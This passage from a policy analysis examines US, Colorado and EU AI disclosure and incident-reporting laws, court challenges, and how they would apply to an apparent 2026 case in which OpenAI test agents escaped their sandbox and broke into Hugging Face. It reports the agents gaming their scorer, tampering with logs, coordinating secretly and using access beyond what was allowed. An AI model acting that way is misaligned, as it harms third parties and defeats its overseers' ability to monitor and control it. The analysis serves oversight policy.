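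The tobacco comparison fits AI because the companies selling the product hold much of the evidence about its dangers and pay for much of the research. But by 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had endorsed that conclusion in 1964. The tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence, whereas the evidence on AI catastrophes is thin and some independent experts doubt the danger too. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, and a fair test would include feared technologies that turned out to be safe. The precedents justify suspicion when an industry asks for more proof. They don't make an AI catastrophe any more likely, though the case for a reporting law doesn't depend on that.

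### Whether disclosure changes behavior

Information also has to reach somebody who will use it. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that this seldom happens. They were writing about loan terms, medical consent forms and privacy notices, which ordinary people have to understand just when they are making a decision about an unfamiliar subject. Most people don't read them, and each new notice leaves less attention for the others. Legislators keep requiring disclosure anyway, because it looks inexpensive and offends few people. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, broad support for AI disclosure is not evidence that it will work.

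Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure can work when people have the information as they make a choice, it changes what they choose, and the company notices and responds. One success they cite is Los Angeles, where restaurants have had to post hygiene grades since 1998. A diner who sees a poor grade at the door can eat elsewhere, and the owner loses business. But this example is weaker than it once looked. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined an early study that credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in Southern California before the grades began.

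AI safety frameworks meet these conditions poorly if customers are the intended readers. Few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's threshold for biological weapons risk, and the thresholds are hard to compare because each company sets its own.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these may tell the public little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. A summary may tell her where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partnerships and information from users.

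Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique applies less to frontier safety disclosures, whose readers are more expert and include officials, researchers, journalists and rival companies. These readers have the time and training to read a long document and can explain it to others. But a developer may still ignore them unless they can impose consequences on it.

Casper and colleagues expect courts to impose that cost. They note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since a plaintiff can use the document at trial. This happened to Ford in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal over a car's design. A company that must document its risks can't protect itself this way. If courts can also compare its practices with those of its competitors, it has a reason to match the best of them. This is plausible, but none of the seven jurisdictions gave courts that power. California has since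 taken a small step with SB 813, which lets a court treat a voluntary audit as relevant evidence.

### Costs for smaller firms

A compliance duty can cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's revenue. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate covers data quality and human oversight as well as documentation, so disclosure alone should cost less.

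It has little bearing on SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois, because those laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even if SB 53 cost such a company $2 million a year, that would be less than 0.4% of its revenue. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and they too have paid to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures on their list, such as risk assessments.

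The objection is much stronger against AB 2013. Popular AI notes that the law sets no minimum company size and has no general exemption for open models. It covers free products, releases going back to January 2022, and developers who substantially modify a system, such as by fine-tuning it. A two-person firm that adapts another developer's open model may have to publish a summary, even if it knows little about the original training data. A size threshold would have resolved most of this objection, but it would also have let small developers of troubling products withhold their data sources.

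### Trade secrets and security

Disclosures can also help competitors and attackers. A company that explains how it selects training data may save a competitor years of trial and error. According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its court papers that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its data sources to work out which data to gather. A description of how an intruder got past a company's safeguards may help the next intruder, at least until the company fixes the weakness.

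Confidential filing is the usual answer. Casper and colleagues propose giving authorities the complete documents and the public redacted versions. The state frontier laws also let developers omit trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

When companies disclose only to a regulator in confidence, outsiders can't check what officials overlook. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) gives the example of researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. They found it only because they could look inside the dataset. Rashkovich is a lawyer at a group that supports AB 2013 in court, but the example doesn't depend on his view of the law. A regulator holding the same dataset in confidence might have found the images if it had the staff and a reason to search.

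xAI asked a federal judge to block AB 2013, but its trade-secret claim failed because it was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that its datasets differed in size from competitors' or were cleaned in a distinctive way, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court. That suggests companies can comply without giving away secrets, though they may do so by publishing summaries too general to help the illustrator.

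xAI also argues that forced publication would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Mondaq considers the law's reach back to 2022 worth watching here, since developers released those older systems without knowing that they would have to describe the data.

### When the government can compel speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it also protects companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

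| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the law dictates | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The interest is substantial, and the law directly advances it without going further than necessary | Either side may win |
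| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

Much therefore depends on whether a judge thinks a disclosure is commercial and uncontroversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, report that courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required anti-abortion pregnancy centers to give, because abortion was a controversial topic.

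Lower courts have since treated subjects unrelated to abortion as controversial. Courts struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, did uphold a local warning about cell phone radiation in 2019. But in 2024 it applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services report the risks they pose to children.

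### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California as AB 2013 took effect at the start of 2026. The law lists 12 topics that a developer's summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny. California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product, which call for a more lenient test.

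On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use or rely on a model. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to root out bias. The judge disagreed because the evidence for that purpose came from a supporter's testimony and nothing in the law requires a company to discuss bias.

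However, he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, the easiest test for California to meet. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He said it was too early to tell whether the law demands more than it needs to, and warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

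The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed skeptical of the company's case. But Popular AI notes that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

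AB 2013 is mainly about data, but legal experts say in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad ruling could undermine other AI transparency laws. Although it defends free speech, the Knight Institute sided against xAI and filed a brief supporting the law, which it summarizes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute argues that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

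### Which duties are most exposed

The Ninth Circuit gave a good indication of its thinking on November 9, when it ruled on two California climate laws. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the result a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that had sued. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court divided the duties:

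- Large companies must report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.
- They need not, for now, report emissions by suppliers and customers. The court held that other people's conduct was too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech.
- Nor do they have to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. These require predictions and value judgments on a contested political subject, so the court applied strict scrutiny here too.

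The ruling is preliminary, and the judges split 2–1. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the dissenting judge would also have blocked the requirement to disclose emissions figures, reasoning that information doesn't become commercial speech merely because investors find it useful.

The case did not involve AI, but if courts apply its reasoning to frontier laws, the duties most open to challenge are those that require a developer to judge how dangerous its models could become. Under SB 53, these include risk assessment summaries and danger thresholds. Both involve predictions about a subject that the President calls a hoax. California could reply that each company chooses its own thresholds and describes tests of its own product, which customers may care about. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also easier to call compelling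 than investors' interest in climate forecasts.

Under strict scrutiny, the state must also show that less restrictive measures would not achieve its aim. The judges in the climate case suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. For AI, the equivalents would be relying on the frameworks companies already publish or restricting dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done. If a company won on this ground, banning dangerous models might therefore look safer in court than requiring companies to report on them.

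Rules requiring training-data summaries are less exposed to legal challenge because the summaries describe what a company has already done. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law written this way is easier to defend but can leave out what safety officials most want to know. For example, a list of data sources doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

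Incident-reporting rules look fairly safe from legal challenge when the reports record a past event, such as the theft of a model. They are easier to challenge when the company must decide whether its model deceived it or escaped its control. Sending the reports only to an agency may help, but it doesn't remove the legal risk. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement to report on risks to children even though companies would have given those reports to the state in confidence.

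In an Illinois audit, letting the auditor inspect records is closer to conduct than speech, but publishing a summary of the findings is compelled speech. Of the main measures, whistleblower protection is probably the least exposed to a compelled-speech challenge, because it governs how an employer treats its staff and does not require the company to say anything.

### Colorado changes its law during the lawsuit

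Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law before any judge had ruled on whether it was constitutional. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) describes the original as the first comprehensive American law on algorithmic discrimination. The law imposed disclosure and risk-mitigation duties on developers of AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, education, financial services, health care and housing. The duties were due to begin on June 30, 2026.

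xAI sued on April 9, arguing among other things that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression. That goes further than its case against AB 2013, because it could also be used against laws that restrict models without requiring anyone to publish anything. The Justice Department, which an executive order had directed to challenge state AI laws, intervened on April 24, according to Digital Policy Alert. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain that the department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It claimed that the act compelled developers to discriminate by protected characteristics such as race, and also allowed them to discriminate in order to promote diversity.

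In May the legislature replaced the act. A company must now tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them and later explain its role, but it does not have to audit the system, according to Yellow Scene, a Colorado magazine. A rejected job applicant may therefore learn that a company used AI to assess her, but nobody has to check whether the system makes the same mistake with thousands of others. The Justice Department's complaint was about discrimination, yet the rewrite also removed duties that would have produced information.

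The act faced other pressures besides the lawsuits. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* notes that Colorado had already delayed it twice. LawFuel also mentions a federal court injunction, but an order at that stage would have paused the act without settling the constitutional claims. According to EPIC, Governor Jared Polis had supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He and many legislators may have wanted a milder law anyway, and the suits gave them a reason to hurry.

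According to EPIC, the new requirements exempt many of the businesses likely to use such systems. The state attorney general has sole power to enforce the law and must write detailed rules before it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

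## Why enacted reporting rules reveal little

A reporting law that passes despite opposition still has to produce usable information. The developer has to notice that something went wrong, decide that it meets the legal definition of an incident, and file a report. Then an investigator has to find the cause, and somebody has to publish it. American reporting rules lose information at each step, probably the most when companies classify incidents, because the state laws leave out most incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

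### Seven choices behind a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care, report incidents. It describes any such system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for two state laws and the main federal bill.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
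|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Both | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments | Frontier developers must report to a state office; the public may | Same, but to the Commerce Department |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and some thefts of a model | Safety, and any theft of a model |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events and one kind of near miss | Harm events and several kinds of near miss |
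| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Official review, optional sharing, anonymized annual summary | Official review, sharing with states that opt in, anonymized annual summary |

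A hazard is a flaw in a system, and a situation arises when that flaw interacts with the world outside the system. A near miss could have caused harm but didn't.

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People describe their mistakes more freely when they don't expect a fine. SB 53 tries to serve both goals. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which can't fine anyone. But the law also lets the Attorney General pass these reports on, so he can evidently see them. He can sue a large developer for violating its own safety framework, and nothing in SB 53 stops him from using the report as evidence. A company that violated its framework therefore has a reason to keep its account of the incident short.

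### Noticing the incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them. In a summary of an outside investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats and tried to tamper with its logs. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board.

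According to OpenAI's technical report, some agents escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

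OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. It says in its report that agents used Artifactory to communicate in unexpected ways in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The company resumed its tests on July 7, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that autonomous agents had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it that day without realizing that the agents were OpenAI's. According to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI identified the attack on Artifactory on July 19. The next day, a week after the attack had ended, it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

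A reporting deadline doesn't shorten such a delay, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and under the FRONTIER Act, has good reason to believe one has occurred. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but the state laws let them decide how closely to monitor their models, so those that monitor less will find fewer incidents to report.

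Reports from other people can fill some of the gap. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

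Members of the public can also file reports through California's system, so Hugging Face could have filed its own. But the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and can choose whether to read the rest.

### Deciding what counts

The RAISE Act copies SB 53's incident definition almost word for word. The FRONTIER Act uses the same four triggers but drops the physical injury requirement from two of them. The table quotes the operative words from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended text from the New York State Senate, and the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

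| Trigger | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, a model's trained parameters | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | Whether or not it causes harm |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Same words |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | "Loss of control of such model" |
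| Deception | Model deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" and so "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Nearly the same words |
| Usual deadline | SB 53: 15 days. RAISE: 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |

All three texts exempt deception during a test designed to elicit it, and all set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

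Together these conditions leave a wide gap. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone. Neither state law would require a report unless the agent also deceived its developer in the specified way. The damage is too small for the catastrophe trigger, and the loss-of-control trigger requires an injury. If the agent also caused one minor injury, the developer would have to report the incident.

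*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the injury condition to California's triggers for loss of control and stolen models. New York's June 2025 text could cover near misses because its test was whether an event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate).

### Applying the three texts to Hugging Face

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack, and the damage that OpenAI and Axios describe is far below $1 billion. The accounts describe stolen credentials and code, but not a stolen model. Deception is therefore the only part of the state definition that could still apply.

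There is a good case that the deception trigger applies. The agents tried to tamper with logs and fool OpenAI's scoring program, and some carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which the definition of catastrophic risk lists as a danger. The exemption for tests probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not lying to OpenAI. But OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test isn't the same as subverting its controls, or that breaking into a software company doesn't make 50 deaths materially more likely. A cautious lawyer would probably file a report, but OpenAI would be the first to decide whether to file one.

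The question would be easier under the FRONTIER Act, which would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack. The Act doesn't define "loss of control", but agents that leave their sandbox and attack another company seem to fit the ordinary meaning, and its exemption for tests covers only deception.

The next table counts from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

| Text | In force in July 2026? | Report required? | To whom | Deadline |
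|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Only if the deception trigger applies | California Office of Emergency Services | August 4 |
| RAISE Act | No, from January 1, 2027 | Same, if the model is within the law's scope | New office in the Department of Financial Services | July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill | Probably, as a loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | July 23 |

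OpenAI told the public about its models' role on July 21, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026), so all three deadlines would have come after that. If the attack on OpenAI's own systems counted as an incident by itself, each deadline would have been at least a day earlier, because OpenAI had identified that attack by July 19.

New York's law, RAISE, also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. CyberScoop reports that the attack was driven mainly by an internal research model that only a few OpenAI employees used. If OpenAI built and ran that model entirely outside New York, RAISE wouldn't cover it. The law could still cover the attack if OpenAI offered the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, in New York.

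The most useful report might have been about the compromise of Artifactory in early July. Under the FRONTIER Act's broader definition, the compromise could have counted as a loss of control even though it caused only an outage. Under the two state laws, an outage that injured nobody could be reportable only as deception. If OpenAI understood by July 7 that its agents were responsible, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by July 10, three days before the attack on Hugging Face ended. Willison's timeline suggests that OpenAI didn't identify the attack on Artifactory until July 19, so this deadline might not have applied. Even if OpenAI had reported by July 10, an official might not have acted in time.

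None of the three reporting sections would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face, because the frontier laws require companies to inform officials, not the victim. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might have required it.

### A breach reported months later

A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June 2026, but Australia's government did not receive a report until September. Applying the American texts to this breach means assuming that a frontier model broke in without its developer's approval and injured nobody. SB 53 and RAISE would again require a report only if the deception trigger applied, because neither treats a loss of privacy as an injury. The FRONTIER Act would probably require one within 72 hours.

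Whether that would have been much faster depends on when the developer found out. If it knew by June 30, a federal report would have been due by July 3. If it found out only in September, it could have met the deadline and still reported the breach three months after it happened. The Hugging Face case shows that discovery can be delayed, though OpenAI's delay was much shorter.

The report would also have gone to an American official. SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the bodies with which California may share reports. New York's office may, but isn't required to, send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's.

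### The difficulty of a wider definition

A wider definition of a reportable incident would cover more near misses but create more work and disputes. Congress passed a law in 2022 to require reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem with "loss of control". An agent that opens a file it shouldn't has arguably escaped some control, but few people would want a federal report every time this happens.

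The number of serious cases looks manageable so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A small office could read dozens of reports a year. But METR's count includes only the incidents it knows about, and the number will probably rise as companies use more agents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

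### What a company has to file

SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to give the cause, attach any logs or say what it has changed. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. New York's reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), require the same items. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary ask for more by regulation.

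A company could meet its reporting duty under SB 53 with a single page. By contrast, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and the outside investigators published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had already published 23 pages.

The penalties also give companies unequal incentives to file. If a large developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the Attorney General will discover an unreported incident and win in court, the expected penalty under SB 53 is at most $100,000, because the law caps fines at $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, a report 30 days late could cost $30 million, for an expected penalty of $3 million at the same odds. These figures leave out the damage to a company's reputation if somebody exposes the incident, which may matter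 more than the fine. A confidential report costs little to prepare, so many companies would probably file in doubtful cases unless the report revealed that they had broken their own rules.

### Who can find out why it happened

In aviation, the organizations that collect reports are separate from those that investigate crashes. Aviation's confidential reporting system began in 1976, after a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss could have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

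NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others describe their mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally won't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot files a report within ten days.

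When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Congress made it an independent agency and gave it the power to subpoena records and witnesses. It can't fine an airline, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier for people to cooperate, and they can't simply refuse a subpoena.

The state AI laws don't promise lenient treatment to companies that report promptly, and SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand logs, question employees or inspect a developer's computers. The Attorney General could obtain evidence in a lawsuit but would usually need some reason to suspect a violation first.

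In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, something like an NTSB for cyberattacks, under an executive order by President Biden. Officials and industry experts served on it. No statute established the board and it had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

The board could still do valuable work when companies cooperated. Its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key. It later admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected its public statement only after the board had asked repeatedly.

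In January 2025 the Trump administration dissolved the board while it was investigating a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. An administration can't abolish the NTSB the same way, because Congress created it by statute. A statute makes an unfinished inquiry much harder to cancel, though it doesn't guarantee good investigations, and a future Congress could cut the agency's budget.

### OpenAI's invited investigators

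OpenAI chose who would investigate the Hugging Face attack, inviting METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information that was important to their conclusions.

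Their findings were much more detailed than a short official form. They described how the agents cooperated and why the agents tried to get into Hugging Face, which is information needed to prevent a similar attack. But they studied the agents' behavior, not the company's oversight, and OpenAI limited the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues say they covered June 26 to July 13, while Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as running from July 7 to 13. Neither period includes the warning signs in May or the events of July 19, when, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents identified a known weakness in a machine that supported their test environment.

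An official investigator with legal powers could have set its own dates and questioned the people who restarted the tests. It might not have had METR's expertise, and OpenAI's lawyers might have fought its demands. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a proposal that would help such an investigator by requiring companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including the model and records of what it did. SB 53 has no similar rule for preserving evidence of an incident.

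### What employees can add

Employees may know about an incident that their company failed to recognize or chose not to report. Beri and Baker (2026) studied what made earlier whistleblowers come forward in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They gave a range where they couldn't establish a fact for every case.

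| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career prospects | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but over 80% of final reports went to someone outside. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Continuing wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years in the cases where Beri and Baker could measure its duration.

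As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample is seriously biased because it contains only famous, successful cases. If a manager listens to an employee and fixes the problem, the case is unlikely to become famous, so the study probably understates how often internal reporting works. Retaliation attracts news coverage, which may make it look more common than it is. Anonymous whistleblowers are also less likely to appear on such lists. The study is better evidence of how severe retaliation can be than of how many whistleblowers suffer it.

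Beri and Baker recommend protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, advice for people who are unsure, enough staff to handle tips, and rewards worth 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. SB 53 provides some of this, but no reward. If California added one at those rates, the law's $1 million cap on penalties would limit the reward to between $100,000 and $300,000 per violation. That is a small sum for a well-paid engineer who risks a career, though the study suggests that most whistleblowers act for other reasons too.

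SB 53's focus on safety staff could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. An engineer who maintains Artifactory might be the first to see that agents had compromised it, but assessing catastrophic risk probably isn't part of that engineer's job. The engineer could rely on older California law only to report a violation, and if the compromise doesn't meet the incident definition, the company may not have violated anything by not reporting it.

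Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This is slightly too strong, since the bill would let any member of the public, including a company's own employees, report an incident confidentially. But the Under Secretary wouldn't have to review the report, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing an employee who filed one.

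### What California's law has produced so far

SB 53 had been in force for almost a year by December 2026, but there was no known public count of the incident reports companies had filed. The law allows this because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until January 1, 2027. If OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, California doesn't have to disclose it. Starting on the same date, the Attorney General must produce a similar annual summary of reports from employees.

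It is equally hard to judge whether California's office has the resources to do its job. SB 53 gives it no money for handling reports, and no separate budget or staff figures for this work are known. New York's fees on large developers should give its new office steadier funding.

The best-known allegation that a company violated SB 53 was based on published documents, not incident reports. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework promised for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation because SB 53 requires companies to publish both the framework and a report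 on each new model. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and could offer a plausible reading under which it had complied. There is no known lawsuit by the Attorney General to enforce SB 53.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was published that December, before SB 53 took effect, so it offers a baseline but can't show whether the law worked. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14. The drop in the average partly reflects new questions and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so it doesn't prove that the same companies became much more secretive.

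Full compliance with SB 53 might not raise these scores much. In the index, companies were least open about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models after release. SB 53's reports on new models cover intended uses and catastrophic risk, but they don't have to include any of those three subjects.

California's first incident summary may be just as hard to interpret. The law doesn't require it to explain what caused the incidents. If only one or two companies filed reports, the office may have to leave out almost everything else to protect their identities. A count of zero for 2026 could mean that no serious incident occurred, that companies failed to notice what their models did, or that OpenAI decided the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify.

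## What happened in Europe, Britain and Asia

Disclosure rules have also stalled, shrunk or arrived late in places that have no fight over state law. Britain's government has a large majority in Parliament, yet it has not passed the frontier AI law it promised in 2024. The European Union (EU) passed a law that makes reporting serious incidents mandatory, but it postponed a large part of that law in July 2026. South Korea passed disclosure requirements and then delayed the fines for breaking them. China has required AI companies to file information with the government since 2023, but the public sees little of it.

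### Two incident duties in Europe

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 under its power to maintain a single market, and the act applies directly in all 27 member countries. The demand for a single set of rules was part of the case for passing the act, whereas in Washington the demand for one national rule has held up disclosure bills.

Article 55 of the act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model carries such risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American cut-off. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the model's provider must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This duty took effect in August 2025,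 five months before California's.

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses loans. Providers report each serious incident to a national authority in the country where it happened. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide for companies, lists deadlines of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases.

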